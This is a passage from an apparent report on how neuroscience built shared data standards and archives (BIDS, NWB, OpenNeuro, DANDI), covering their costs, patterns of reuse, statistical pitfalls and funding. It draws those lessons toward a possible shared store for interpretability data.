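The folder `anat` is for images of the brain's anatomy, `dwi` for diffusion scans (which trace its nerve fibers) and `func` for fMRI. A file name lists keys and values, then the type of data. For example, `sub-01_task-stopsignal_bold.nii.gz` contains participant 1's fMRI images from the stop-signal task, in which people sometimes have to hold back a response. A program can find every scan of this task by matching names, without opening any files.

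The matching `events.tsv` file is a table of what happened during the scan. A row with onset 12.0, duration 1.5 and trial type "stop" means that a stop trial began 12 seconds into the scan and lasted 1.5 seconds.

Settings go into small text files. A file at the top of the dataset applies to every participant unless a file further down overrides it. Suppose `task-stopsignal_bold.json` gives the time between images as 2 seconds, but the scanner took 2.5 seconds for participant 7. The laboratory adds a file with the prefix `sub-07_` to that participant's folder and changes nothing for the other 28. This avoids repetition, but a program may have to look in several places for one setting, and BIDS developers still disagree about whether to keep the rule.

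BIDS requires very little. For a task scan, a laboratory has to supply the task's name, the time between images and the timing of events. A validator program reports an error if any of these is missing, but only a warning if the file lacks something that particular analyses need, such as the order in which the scanner recorded each image's slices. The scanner's manufacturer is optional. The developers call this the "80/20 rule", meaning that the format should work for most people most of the time and some data won't fit.

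The validator also looks for likely mistakes, such as times in milliseconds where BIDS expects seconds, or a scan missing for one participant. It runs in a web browser without uploading anything, so hospitals can use it on confidential scans. Most SAE software has no comparable check for similar mistakes, such as a dictionary scaled by the wrong factor.

Converting their data to BIDS also let laboratories use BIDS Apps, which are analysis programs that run on any BIDS dataset and come packaged with all the software they need. For example, fMRIPrep prepares scans for statistical analysis, and MRIQC measures their quality. A laboratory can use both without sharing a file. The developers dropped "Open" from the format's original name to make this clear.

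### How BIDS grew

The first version of BIDS covered only MRI. Anyone can propose an extension, and if it fits the scope of BIDS, the maintainers give it a number. A small team then drafts the rules in a public document where anyone can comment. Before adding magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, the team polled researchers who use it. In 97% of the 78 entries, the respondent was willing to try the format. By December 2023, BIDS had incorporated 11 extensions, including ones for microscopy and genetic information.

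The BIDS developers also turned down requests from some researchers to store images in MINC, a format that Poldrack and colleagues consider technically superior to the one BIDS uses. Allowing both would have meant more work for the developers of every tool, so the BIDS developers chose the format that most software could already read.

Processed data proved much harder to standardize than raw scans, because researchers can process a scan in an almost unlimited number of ways and disagree about which steps to record. Work on a standard for processed data began in 2017, and after several meetings the developers published a draft in December 2018. In June 2020 they released only the principles common to all processed data and left the details for later proposals. Dictionaries, feature records and labels are also processed data, so anyone who wants to standardize them should expect similar difficulty.

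Another problem was that the developers kept the rules in both an English specification and the validator's code, and the two versions became inconsistent. They now keep the rules in one machine-readable file, which they use to generate parts of the English text and to run a new validator. Poldrack and colleagues wish they had done this earlier.

By June 2023, OpenNeuro held more than 850 BIDS datasets with data from over 34,000 people. Most BIDS data probably isn't public. Poldrack and colleagues estimate that laboratories have converted well over 100,000 datasets. They base this partly on MRIQC, which reports the images it processes to a central server unless the user opts out. The estimate is rough because many BIDS users never run MRIQC.

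### Two attempts at a format for neurons

Neurophysiologists record the activity of neurons with electrodes or with microscopes that detect glowing proteins, and they often film the animal's behavior at the same time. Their equipment produces files in many formats, and by the mid-2010s there were also several competing proposals for a common one. *Methods for Specifying Scientific Data Standards and Modeling Relationships* lists some of these, including Orca, from the Allen Institute for Brain Science, a large nonprofit laboratory.

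In 2014 the Allen Institute joined other research organizations, foundations and a company to start Neurodata Without Borders (NWB), according to INCF's *New paper about the Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) standards effort* (2022). A one-year pilot project produced the first version of its format. Rübel, Tritt and colleagues, who built the successor, write in *The Neurodata Without Borders ecosystem for neurophysiological data science* (2022) that the first version covered too few kinds of experiment, lacked dependable software for reading and writing files, and was "hard to use and unreliable in practice".

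Software engineers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory then rebuilt the format with neuroscientists and released NWB 2.0 in early 2019. An NWB file normally holds everything from one recording session. The rules for its contents, called the schema, define general data types and build more specific ones from them. A `TimeSeries` stores the values, unit and timing of any measurement repeated over time. An `ElectricalSeries` is a `TimeSeries` of voltages that must also refer to a table of the electrodes and their positions. A program that can plot any `TimeSeries` can therefore plot an `ElectricalSeries`.

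All the times in a file refer to one clock. For a measurement with starting time $t_0$ and $r$ samples per second, sample $i$ (counting from 0) was taken at

$$t_i = t_0 + \frac{i}{r}$$

Suppose the electrodes started at 0.5 seconds and took 30,000 samples per second. A neuron that fired at sample 60,000 fired at 0.5 + 60,000/30,000 = 2.5 seconds. If a camera started at 1.0 seconds and took 30 frames per second, it recorded frame 45 at 1.0 + 45/30 = 2.5 seconds, so that frame shows what the animal was doing when the neuron fired. If the two recordings were in separate files with separate clocks, a researcher would first have to find out how far apart they started.

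Rübel and colleagues kept the schema separate from the software and from the way files are stored on disk, so that each could change without breaking the others. This also made the format easier to extend. A laboratory with an unusual experiment can define a new type, publish it in a public catalog and use it immediately with the normal software. One extension in the catalog stores the output of large simulations of brain circuits, with a table of the parts of each simulated cell. If a type becomes popular, its makers can propose it for the main schema, so other people test it on real data before it becomes part of the standard. The NWB team reviews the proposal first, then a working group of likely users, then the public.

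### Getting data into NWB

Converting old files is the hardest part for most laboratories. NWB's developers have run workshops, which drew more than 600 scientists in 2020, and have provided experts to write conversion software for individual laboratories. A newer tool, *NeuroConv*, reads 47 formats from recording equipment and analysis programs. It reads a file, extracts any description it finds, lets the user fill in the gaps and writes an NWB file. For a simple recording, this takes about five lines of code. NeuroConv's developers worked with more than 50 laboratories.

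NeuroConv's developers still see several obstacles to wider use. Many laboratories lack the programming skills to use it. Recording systems often omit important details or store them inconsistently, so someone has to remember what was missing. Experiments that combine several devices are harder to convert because the user has to align the devices' clocks. Installing the converter can also be difficult, since reading two formats may require incompatible versions of the same software. NeuroConv avoids this by letting users install support for only the formats they need.

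Laboratories that like the format have faced such problems too. Pierré, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *A perspective on neuroscience data standardization with Neurodata Without Borders*, call NWB a powerful solution for managing, analyzing and sharing data, and discuss their own efforts with it. García Murillo, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *NDI*, propose leaving the files as they are and giving programs one set of commands to read data in any format. Laboratories then don't have to convert their files, but someone still has to describe how each laboratory arranges them. The nnterp library takes a similar approach to the names of hook points.

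The main archive for NWB files is DANDI, which the US government's BRAIN Initiative supports. Researchers can add data throughout a project. When they release a version, the archive freezes it and gives it a permanent identifier, so a paper can cite exactly the data it used. DANDI takes much of the information for its search page from the files, so depositors don't have to retype the species or recording method. Visitors can also analyze recordings on DANDI's computers without downloading them.

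Rübel and colleagues report in one part of their 2022 paper that more than 53 laboratories and research organizations use NWB, and in another that more than 36 laboratories do. Both numbers are small for a field the size of neurophysiology.

### Why did some formats spread?

Most explanations come from people who built the successful formats, and nobody has tested these explanations by experiment. Poldrack and colleagues also warn that luck played a part. Still, the three cases differ in useful ways.

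Simplicity seems to help a format get adopted. Brain imagers adopted BIDS after XCEDE had failed to catch on, and much of the difference was that they could read and write BIDS files without special training. But XCEDE also had little support in analysis software, so the comparison doesn't show how much simplicity mattered. NWB is more complicated than BIDS and still gained users, with a lot of help from paid engineers. A field without money for such help probably needs a simpler format.

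The evidence is somewhat better for tools that benefit people immediately. The number of distinct images from BIDS datasets in MRIQC's records grew steadily from 2018 to 2023, so many people were using the format for their own analyses. Poldrack and colleagues think the apps "almost certainly" increased adoption. The records can't show whether people converted their data in order to use the apps or had already converted it for another reason. Still, the fMRI Data Center offered depositors little in return for a week's work, whereas people who use a common format already benefit from SAELens and Neuronpedia.

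Automatic checking lets an archive grow without hiring more curators. These rates come from dividing the number of datasets by the time each archive took to collect them:

| Archive | Period | Datasets | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI Data Center | 2000 to 2007 | 107 | 15 |
| OpenfMRI, after it adopted BIDS | December 2015 to June 2016 | 13 | about 26 |
| OpenNeuro | 2017 to June 2023 | more than 850 | about 140 |

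Checking can't explain the whole increase, because internet connections also became much faster, researchers became more willing to share, and OpenNeuro took over datasets from OpenfMRI. But staff who had to convert every dataset by hand would have struggled to keep up with 140 a year.

The effect of funders' rules is harder to judge, because none of the work on BIDS or NWB described here compares deposits before and after such a rule. In 2003 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began to expect applicants who asked for $500,000 or more in a single year to include a plan for sharing data. The BRAIN Initiative later adopted its own policy, under which researchers deposit data in designated archives. Since January 2023, the NIH has required a plan for managing and sharing data with almost every application for research that will produce scientific data. The 2023 policy can't explain the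 growth of BIDS up to June of that year, because research under the new plans had barely begun. It also leaves the choice of format largely to researchers, so on its own it could produce many shared files in such varied formats that no single program can read them all.

Funders have had a clearer effect by paying for archives, formats and software. The BRAIN Initiative supported DANDI and much of the development of BIDS, and the NIH funded NWB's software, as Berkeley Lab announced in 2018. Researchers who were required to share their data therefore had software to prepare it and somewhere to put it.

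A large early adopter can help but isn't essential. The Allen Institute helped found NWB although it had its own format, and its public recordings gave others real NWB files to work with. BIDS had no comparable partner during its early development, when neither the Human Connectome Project nor UK Biobank adopted it. Poldrack and colleagues believe the two projects' support would have made BIDS stronger, and they want funders to require large projects to use community standards.

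Timing probably mattered as well. When work on BIDS began, people had been imaging the human brain for more than 30 years. Most MRI researchers already used the same image format, and BIDS had no established rival for organizing the files. NWB had to compete with several other formats and needed a second attempt. In interpretability, the SAELens files for a dictionary are the closest equivalent to that shared image format. Methods for writing and scoring labels are changing much faster, so a detailed standard for labels would be more likely to need replacing.

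## What did data sharing cost neuroscience, and what did it return?

Neuroscientists share far more data now than they did when the fMRI Data Center stopped taking deposits. The laboratories that collect the data do most of the extra work of sharing it, while other people write most of the papers that reuse it.

### What depositors pay

Nobody seems to have measured how many hours a laboratory spends preparing a dataset for others. The closest figure is the "very frustrating week" that Gorgolewski described for the fMRI Data Center, which predated BIDS. Later accounts describe the work but don't say how long it takes. Markiewicz, Gorgolewski and colleagues (2021) say in *The OpenNeuro resource for sharing of neuroscience data* that converting data to BIDS is still an obstacle for many researchers. Depositors also have to remove 18 kinds of personal identifier and usually erase the faces from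 the scans. De Vries, Siegle and colleagues (2023) report in *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* the criticism that laboratories recording from neurons often need a dedicated programmer to produce NWB files.

The median OpenNeuro dataset has 23 participants. At the $1,000 per session that Markiewicz and colleagues use, scanning each participant once would cost $23,000. A week of a researcher's time might add a tenth to that, but several months of a programmer's time could cost as much as the scans.

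The Allen Institute spent much more. Its shared recordings of the mouse visual system took a team of scientists, hardware and software engineers, research associates and project managers. The team also wrote detailed guides, tutorials and a software package for downloading the data. For the first survey, it built a website with plots for every cell, but it stopped building such sites because they were expensive and most users preferred working directly with the files. De Vries and colleagues don't think most academic laboratories could produce anything similar.

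A laboratory can avoid most of this work by uploading its files as they are to a general website such as Figshare or Zenodo, but each user then has to figure out the files alone. If conversion takes a depositor 40 hours and saves each user 10, it reduces the total work only when more than four people use the data. Most datasets don't have that many known users, although the laboratory may also benefit when a new member takes over an old project.

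Depositors also worry that someone else will publish findings from their data first. OpenNeuro lets them keep a dataset private for 36 months and apply for up to 12 more, according to *The BRAIN Initiative data-sharing ecosystem*. The Allen Institute instead released its recordings before publishing its own analyses. Less than a month after one release, an outside group posted a preprint that used the recordings, but only to check a result from its own experiment, so the institute lost nothing. There seem to be no good figures on how often depositors lose a discovery this way.

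### Who reuses shared data?

The most detailed count is by Milham, Craddock and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the impact of shared brain imaging data*. They studied five collections of brain scans in the International Neuroimaging Data-sharing Initiative (INDI), which several of them had helped to build. Four of the collections, including ABIDE on autism and ADHD-200 on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, pool scans that groups around the world already had. Researchers made the fifth, the Rockland sample, specifically for sharing.

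Milham and colleagues searched the full text of publications for the collections' names and found 1,541 candidates. Research assistants then read the relevant passages, with two people judging each publication and a third settling disagreements. By March 2017, 913 publications had used the data, including 58 theses.

Research teams with no data contributor wrote 90.3% of these publications. But Milham and colleagues counted people as contributors only if they were authors on the paper that announced the collection. They also examined 189 articles that used the Rockland sample. The project's leaders did not co-write 167 of them, but only 76 of the 189 (40%) came from people with no detectable link to the leaders through earlier joint papers.

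Contributors benefited too. Their median paper on ADHD-200 used 286 more scans than its authors had contributed, and their median paper on ABIDE used 142.5 more. A fifth of the ABIDE contributors' papers used fewer scans than their authors had contributed, mainly because pooling let them select participants more narrowly.

Some researchers fear that good journals won't accept papers based on other people's data. Milham and colleagues compared 80 autism studies that used ABIDE with 1,834 that didn't, and the two groups appeared in journals of nearly the same rank. This is reassuring, although a comparison of published papers can't show how many the journals rejected.

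Other groups have counted reuse of their own collections in similar ways:

| Collection | Counted up to | Publications that reused the data |
|---|---|---|
| INDI brain scans | March 2017 | 913 |
| OpenNeuro | June 2021 | 165 |
| Allen Institute's visual recordings | end of 2022 | 104 |

The 104 publications on the Allen Institute's recordings had first authors at 50 institutions. De Vries and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some wanted data their own laboratories couldn't collect, some wanted to check their findings on independent data, and others were interested in unusual features of the recordings, such as the number of brain regions they covered.

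Several users made discoveries that the institute hadn't planned for. Its electrodes were meant for the visual cortex and the thalamus, but on the way they passed through the hippocampus, a region important for memory. One outside group found that many hippocampal neurons responded to particular moments of a film shown to the mice. These responses disappeared when the frames were shown in random order, while responses in the visual cortex persisted.

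*Bibliometric analysis of neuroscience publications quantifies the impact of data sharing* covers NeuroMorpho.Org, a collection of digital tracings of neurons' shapes. Researchers kept reusing tracings at the same rate for at least 16 years after their release, and this nearly doubled the number of peer-reviewed discoveries from them. Data on AI models may not stay useful as long because, unlike mouse neurons, models go out of date when companies release new ones.

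DANDI, the archive for NWB files, seems to have no comparable count. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* reports that it holds about 885 terabytes in more than 800 datasets and that total downloads passed 8 petabytes in 2025. That is about nine times the size of the archive, but it doesn't show how many studies used the data, because one person who downloads a large recording repeatedly adds as much to the total as several people who each download it once for a study.

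In *Neuroscience's open-data revolution is just getting started*, published in The Transmitter, Benjamin Dichter writes that comparatively few researchers use data from DANDI and similar collections. His company has a financial stake in DANDI's success, so he has little reason to understate its use. He thinks many scientists don't know what data is available or how to work with it, and that the field still values new data more than old.

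Some researchers work entirely with other people's published recordings. *HIPPIE*, a 2026 paper on a model for analyzing electrical recordings, used only data from earlier studies, including three datasets on DANDI.

### How much money did reuse save?

Milham and colleagues estimate that INDI saved between $893 million and $1.7 billion. They took the number of people whose scans each publication used and multiplied it by the cost of recruiting, assessing and scanning one person. This cost ranged from $1,000 for the simplest collection to between $5,000 and $10,000 for ABIDE. If publication $i$ used $n_i$ people at a cost of $c_i$ each, the estimate is

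$$\text{savings} = \sum_i c_i\,n_i$$

More than half of the total comes from ABIDE. Its share is $995.56 million at $10,000 per person, which implies 99,556 participants across the 190 publications. ABIDE has only 1,112 participants, so the calculation counts each of them about 90 times. At the same prices, collecting the data in all five INDI collections once would cost roughly $15 million to $23 million.

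The amount saved is what the users would otherwise have spent, and most of them would probably have spent much less. Many would have done a smaller study or none. A better formula would be

$$\text{savings} = \sum_i p_i\,c_i\,m_i - S$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that the team would have collected its own data, $m_i$ is the number of people it could have afforded to scan, and $S$ is the cost of preparing and storing the shared data. Nobody knows these values, but they make a large difference. The average ABIDE publication used 524 people. Suppose that only one team in ten would have done its own study, with 50 people each. The 19 studies would have needed 950 people, at a cost of $4.75 million if each person costs $5,000. The original method gives $498 million at the same price.

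About 10% of the INDI publications had data contributors among their authors. The estimate counts these contributors' own scans as savings, although they had already paid for them.

Markiewicz and colleagues use the same method for OpenNeuro. Repeating the scans in its 165 reuse publications would take more than 21,000 visits and cost about $21 million, at $1,000 per visit. One of those publications tested the program fMRIPrep on 40 datasets to find where it failed. No one would have run 40 brain imaging studies to test a program, so this part of the $21 million isn't a saving. The test still helped the developers, who improved the program as they went along.

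These estimates may also leave out some benefits. Markiewicz and colleagues searched for the word "OpenNeuro" and so missed papers that used the same data under the archive's old name, OpenfMRI. A discovery that nobody would have made without shared data can also be worth more than the scans it relied on. The dollar figures are best read as a measure of how much data people analyzed.

INDI's more than 15,000 datasets took up about 10 terabytes, which would cost $210 a month to store at the Amazon price given earlier. Even if the true savings were only a few million dollars, they would easily cover that. It is harder to say whether they would also cover the cost of the depositors' time, since no one recorded how much time they spent.

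### Most datasets attract little reuse

A few datasets account for much of the reuse. De Vries and colleagues looked at CRCNS, a website of recordings for computational neuroscience that a single laboratory started in 2008. A review called *Psilocybin effects on brain functional connectivity* lists repeat uses of datasets in one small field, brain scans of people who took the drug psilocybin. Together with OpenNeuro, they show a similar pattern:

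| Collection | Datasets | Reused at least once | Most popular datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenNeuro | 604 | 111 (18%) | one used in 28 publications |
| CRCNS | 150 | 28 (19%) | four reused more than 10 times each |
| Psilocybin scans | 20 | 7 (35%) | one with 7 of the 17 repeat uses |

The figures for OpenNeuro and CRCNS are probably too low. Some datasets were new when they were counted, and authors often don't say clearly whose data they used. A dataset can also be useful without appearing in a second publication, for example when a reader downloads it to check the first one. Still, if an archive asks for equally careful preparation of every dataset, depositors will do much of that work for data that few people ever open. This is an argument for asking little of depositors at first and improving the records of datasets that become popular.

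Heavy reuse of one dataset can also spread the same error across many papers. If the participants in the most popular psilocybin dataset were unusual by chance, the original paper and the seven later ones that reused its data could all be wrong in the same way, and a reader counting papers might mistake them for eight independent confirmations.

De Vries and colleagues think that better descriptions and a single searchable index would direct people to neglected datasets. This would help when data are hard to find, but some datasets are popular because they are larger or better documented. One user told them he had looked at several open datasets and chosen theirs because it had the best documentation.

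### What large shared collections revealed about small studies

Many researchers use brain imaging to look for links between people's brains and traits such as intelligence or symptoms of depression. A typical imaging study has about 25 participants. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) tested whether that is enough, using scans of about 50,000 people from the Human Connectome Project, UK Biobank and the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study. They repeatedly drew smaller groups from these data, treated each as a separate study, and checked how often the results agreed.

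Most links were very weak. In one carefully cleaned sample, only 1% of correlations were stronger than 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Results became more reliable only when the groups had thousands of people.

A short calculation shows why. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If the true value is 0.06, a study this small will usually find nothing. If it does find something, the result will be more than six times too large, or even have the wrong sign. The number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation $r$ is roughly

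$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{r}\right)^2 + 3$$

For $r = 0.06$, this gives about 2,200 people for a single test, and a study that tests many brain regions needs more.

Other researchers dispute how widely this applies. Marek and colleagues' main calculations relate one brain measurement at a time to a trait. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) reply in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that models combining signals from many regions can give repeatable results with fewer people. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, argue that better design also helps, such as choosing participants who differ more in the trait of interest. Marek and colleagues' result also doesn't apply to studies that compare the same person's brain during different tasks, where the effects are usually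 much larger.

No single laboratory could have scanned 50,000 people. The scans came from the three projects, not from small laboratories uploading their old data. All three planned from the beginning to collect data for others to use, and they had the money to scan thousands of people in a consistent way. A collection like OpenNeuro, where participants in different datasets do different tasks, would have been much less suitable. It is better for questions that need variety, such as whether a program works on data from many scanners.

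### Seventy teams and one dataset

Shared data also let researchers measure how much a result depends on who analyzes it. The Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS), published in 2020, gave 70 teams the same fMRI scans. The scans, described in *fMRI data of mixed gambles*, came from 108 people who decided whether to accept gambles that could win or lose them money. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses, such as whether activity in a certain region changed with the size of the possible loss, and answered yes or no to each. The teams also submitted brain maps of the strength of the evidence at every point.

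No two teams analyzed the data in exactly the same way. According to *The Failure of Blobology*, 84% of teams answered yes to one hypothesis and about 6% answered yes to some others, so most teams agreed on those. For five of the nine hypotheses, between about a fifth and just over a third of teams answered yes. A reader who saw only one team's paper could easily have got the minority answer on those five.

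The teams' maps agreed much more than their yes-or-no answers did. *Go Figure* points out that many of the maps were strongly correlated before the teams applied a threshold, the cutoff above which they counted activity as significant. If the cutoff is 3.1, for example, and two teams calculate values of 3.0 and 3.2 for the same region, their results are almost the same, but the first team answers no and the second yes. When the organizers combined all the teams' maps, they found clear activity in some regions.

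The organizers also ran prediction markets, in which researchers bet on how many teams would report a significant result for each hypothesis. The bettors expected too many positive results, even when they had analyzed the data themselves.

One laboratory running several analyses of its own data couldn't have reproduced the habits of 70 independent groups. The organizers shared the teams' maps as well as the scans, and other researchers have since used them. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* used the maps from 55 teams to test methods for combining results that come from the same data. An archive of only the teams' yes-or-no answers would have hidden most of their agreement. Feature records that keep only a latent's strongest activations have a similar weakness.

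### Repeated tests on the same data

When many people look for patterns in one dataset, some will find patterns that are there only by chance. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of this for each test. If there are no real effects and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in $m$ tests is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^m$$

which is 40% for 10 tests and 99.4% for 100. Someone who runs ten tests in one paper is supposed to correct for this by using a stricter threshold. But if ten people each publish one test on the same public data, usually nobody corrects for the other nine.

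Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, illustrate an inconsistency in how researchers correct for multiple tests, using two tests that give p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect. A researcher who runs both tests has to halve the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, so only the first result is significant. If a second researcher runs the second test a year later, each uses the 0.05 threshold and both results are significant, although the data and the tests are the same.

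They tried this on the Human Connectome Project's data, comparing 182 measures of behavior with the thickness of the brain's outer layer in 68 places, for a total of 12,376 tests. When they corrected for all the tests together, two findings remained. They then treated each behavior as the subject of a separate imaginary paper and corrected only for that paper's 68 tests. This gave 30 or 44 findings, depending on the type of correction, and about 30 of the 182 papers had at least one positive finding.

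Thompson and colleagues consider most of the additional findings false, which may be too pessimistic. If each paper limits its own risk of a false finding to 5% and the assumptions behind the tests hold, chance should produce false findings in at most about nine of the 182 papers. Some of the other additional findings may be real but too weak to survive the strictest correction.

They compare three ways for later researchers to correct for earlier tests. With alpha-debt, the threshold for test number $i$ is $0.05/i$. With alpha-spending, all users of a dataset share a total risk of 5%, and each test uses up half of what is left. For independent tests without real effects, the results are:

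| | No correction | Alpha-debt | Alpha-spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for test 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Threshold for test 2 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| Threshold for test 10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Chance of a false positive in 10 tests | 40% | 14% | 5% |
| Chance of a false positive in 100 tests | 99.4% | 23% | 5% |

Alpha-spending keeps the overall risk of false positives constant, but the tenth researcher to use the data can detect only very strong effects. The people who collected the data also have to accept a stricter threshold for their own first test, which gives them a reason not to share. Alpha-debt doesn't require that stricter threshold, but the overall risk keeps growing. Alpha-investing relaxes the threshold after a positive finding and tightens it after a negative one, so it requires a record of every test in the order they were run. No archive has such a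 record, because researchers rarely publish tests that find nothing.

Not everyone has to make these corrections. Statisticians correct for tests within a "family", meaning tests that address the same question or explore data without a specific hypothesis. A researcher with a truly different question could therefore argue that earlier tests are irrelevant. Thompson and colleagues accept this argument if the researcher justifies it, but they don't think a new author or a later date is enough justification.

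Archives can reduce the problem without changing anyone's threshold. They could announce a dataset before releasing it, so that researchers can register their hypotheses in advance. They could also withhold part of the data and let researchers check findings against it, as organizers of machine learning competitions do. Researchers could also treat any finding from public data as tentative until it has been tested on new data.

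Checking a finding on new data would be much easier in interpretability than in neuroscience, at least for open models. A new brain scan costs about $1,000, but anyone who finds a pattern in stored activations can run the model on new text and see whether the pattern is still there. A repository of activations from a model that outsiders can't run would have the same problem as a public collection of brain scans.

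### Credit for the people who collect the data

Universities judge researchers largely by their publications, and people who reuse data often don't cite it properly. De Vries and colleagues describe a dataset for testing software that estimates neurons' activity from glowing proteins. Google Scholar lists five citations of the dataset, but they think more than 100 publications have probably used it. Many cited only the original paper or the website, and some cited nothing. De Vries and colleagues now regret that the Allen Institute didn't make permanent identifiers central to its own releases.

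In *Making Data Sharing Count*, Gorgolewski, Margulies and Milham (2013) suggested publishing data papers, which are peer-reviewed descriptions of datasets, so that the people who collected the data can be cited. Journals now publish many of these. According to *The Role of Data Papers in Scientific Data Dissemination and Reuse*, they bring recognition, but most of their citations are for background information and don't involve reuse of the data. A committee therefore can't rely on citation counts to tell whether anyone used a dataset.

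Sharing may also bring the original research more citations, as the study of NeuroMorpho.Org found for articles whose authors had shared their tracings. Well-known laboratories may be more likely to share, though, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from sharing. The same researchers built a free tool that notifies depositors when someone has reused their data. UKSG's *A new system for measuring data reuse and research impact* describes a language model that searches the full text of articles for reuse that the citations don't show. Its developers have tried it on 6,000 articles.

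An archive can also make credit a condition of access. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative reviews each research proposal and requires users to name the consortium as an author. Other projects share data only with people who contribute their own. Both arrangements reward the people who produced the data, but a contributors-only rule would have excluded most of the teams that used INDI. To give users as much freedom as possible, INDI did not ask to be named as an author. As a result, Milham and colleagues needed five research assistants to find out who had used its data.

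## Who would pay for a shared store, and who would run it?

Tracking reuse, correcting records and helping depositors require paid staff. A handful of people do most of this work in interpretability, on grants that last a few years at most.

### Neuronpedia and SAELens

Neuronpedia's first funding was $2,500 in July 2023, according to *Regranting in 2026*. It came through Manifund, a website where chosen grantmakers give out donors' money. Austin Chen, who made the grant, thought three or four weeks of comparable software work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000.

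The most detailed public budget for the site dates from early 2024, when Lin asked for $250,000 to run it for a year. Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* gives most of the items per month. Over a year they come to:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Taxes | $90,000 |
| Lin's living costs | $60,000 to $84,000 |
| Servers and databases | $36,000 to $60,000 |
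| Contractors and other help | $36,000 |

Between 60% and 70% of the money would have gone to supporting one person, Lin, who was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the coding, design, bug fixing and grant applications. The earlier grants had run out by 9 February 2024, so Lin was paying the bills personally. The Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from advanced technology, later funded the site.

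That request is also the closest thing to a published proposal for a shared store. Lin took the databases that biomedical researchers share as a model, but thought nobody yet knew which interpretability data would be most useful to share. Lin therefore planned to work closely with researchers and build whatever they needed next. Neuronpedia has kept to that plan, which helps explain why it supports so many new methods and why its older records are inconsistent.

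A group called Decode Research now runs both Neuronpedia and SAELens. Neuronpedia lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters but does not give amounts. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* states that the site has no plans to make money and that its fiscal sponsor, which receives donations on its behalf, is Ashgro.

The grants with public amounts are small. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, makes grants through Manifund. His Manifund page, *Neel Nanda*, lists $6,800 for SAELens and other Decode projects and $13,000 of "bridge funding" for TransformerLens. Many of the studies in earlier sections depend on these two libraries.

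Losing one person can leave a large gap in such a small group. In Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, the funder regretted that Curt Tigges, the main person at Decode with a research background, had decided to leave. The researcher David Chanin was willing to get involved, and the funder had asked him to apply for the grant.

Lin has made the site easier for someone else to take over. Before opening the code in March 2025, the team paused most major changes for two months to clean up and document the code. Lin still considered poor documentation the biggest risk, because outsiders might not be able to use what they had downloaded. Storing a copy of the five terabytes of data would cost only about $100 a month at Amazon's price, so losing the team would be a bigger problem than losing the data.

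Copies have kept some early work available. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, the source of some of Neuronpedia's first data. Hugging Face's *Neuronpedia* lists at least seven GPT-2 dictionaries whose names mark them as OpenAI's, so researchers can get them without relying on OpenAI's servers.

### Companies and the National Science Foundation

Google DeepMind and Alibaba made their large releases with their own staff and computers, and neither seems to have published the cost. A company can stop making such releases whenever its priorities change, as DeepMind's did in 2025. Hugging Face hosts files for free but doesn't guarantee that they will still be available in ten years.

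Investors have put far more into private interpretability work. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* describes a single funding round 200 times the size of Lin's 2024 budget. Goodfire has published dictionaries and neuron descriptions, but it needs to earn money from its tools, so it has less reason to maintain a free public store.

NDIF, the shared inference service, has the largest known public grant in this area, $9 million announced by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* shows that the agreement runs from May 2024 to April 2028 and that NSF pays in stages. NSF had committed $1.6 million at first and $6.2 million by August 2025.

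This averages $2.25 million a year, nine times Lin's request. NDIF also gets computing time from a national program, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, so the grant doesn't cover the full cost of the service. NDIF lists five professors, three software engineers and an outreach manager. Its 11 advisory board members all come from universities and their computing centers.

Separately, Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research* (2024) records about $1.1 million over two years for research by David Bau, NDIF's director. This money could keep some of the same people employed, but it doesn't pay for the service.

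### What happened to the brain archives

The archives for brain data have had steadier support. Most of it comes from NIH grants, whose records are public. The 2024 awards below appear in NIH's *DANDI*, NIH's *OpenNeuro* and NIH's *Advancing Standardization of Neurophysiology Data Through Dissemination of NWB*:

| Project | Award for 2024 | End of grant |
|---|---|---|
| DANDI (archive for recordings from neurons) | $1.90 million | April 2029 |
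| OpenNeuro (archive for brain scans) | $1.45 million | May 2028 |
| NWB (file format) | $1.06 million | February 2026 |

In 2020, NIH gave DANDI $1.28 million and OpenNeuro $1.01 million, and both awards have since grown by more than 40%. Storage is probably a small part of the total. Storing DANDI's 885 terabytes at Amazon's price would cost about $220,000 a year, or 12% of its 2024 award.

The data format has had more trouble with funding. The Transmitter's *Neurophysiology data-sharing system faces funding cliff* reports that the team behind NWB had found no replacement for its main grant, which had provided more than $1 million a year since 2021. The grant paid for researcher training, software maintenance and support for new kinds of experiment. Oliver Rübel, one of the project's two leaders, said "we're not filling potholes anymore", comparing the format to a road that will keep working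 for a while.

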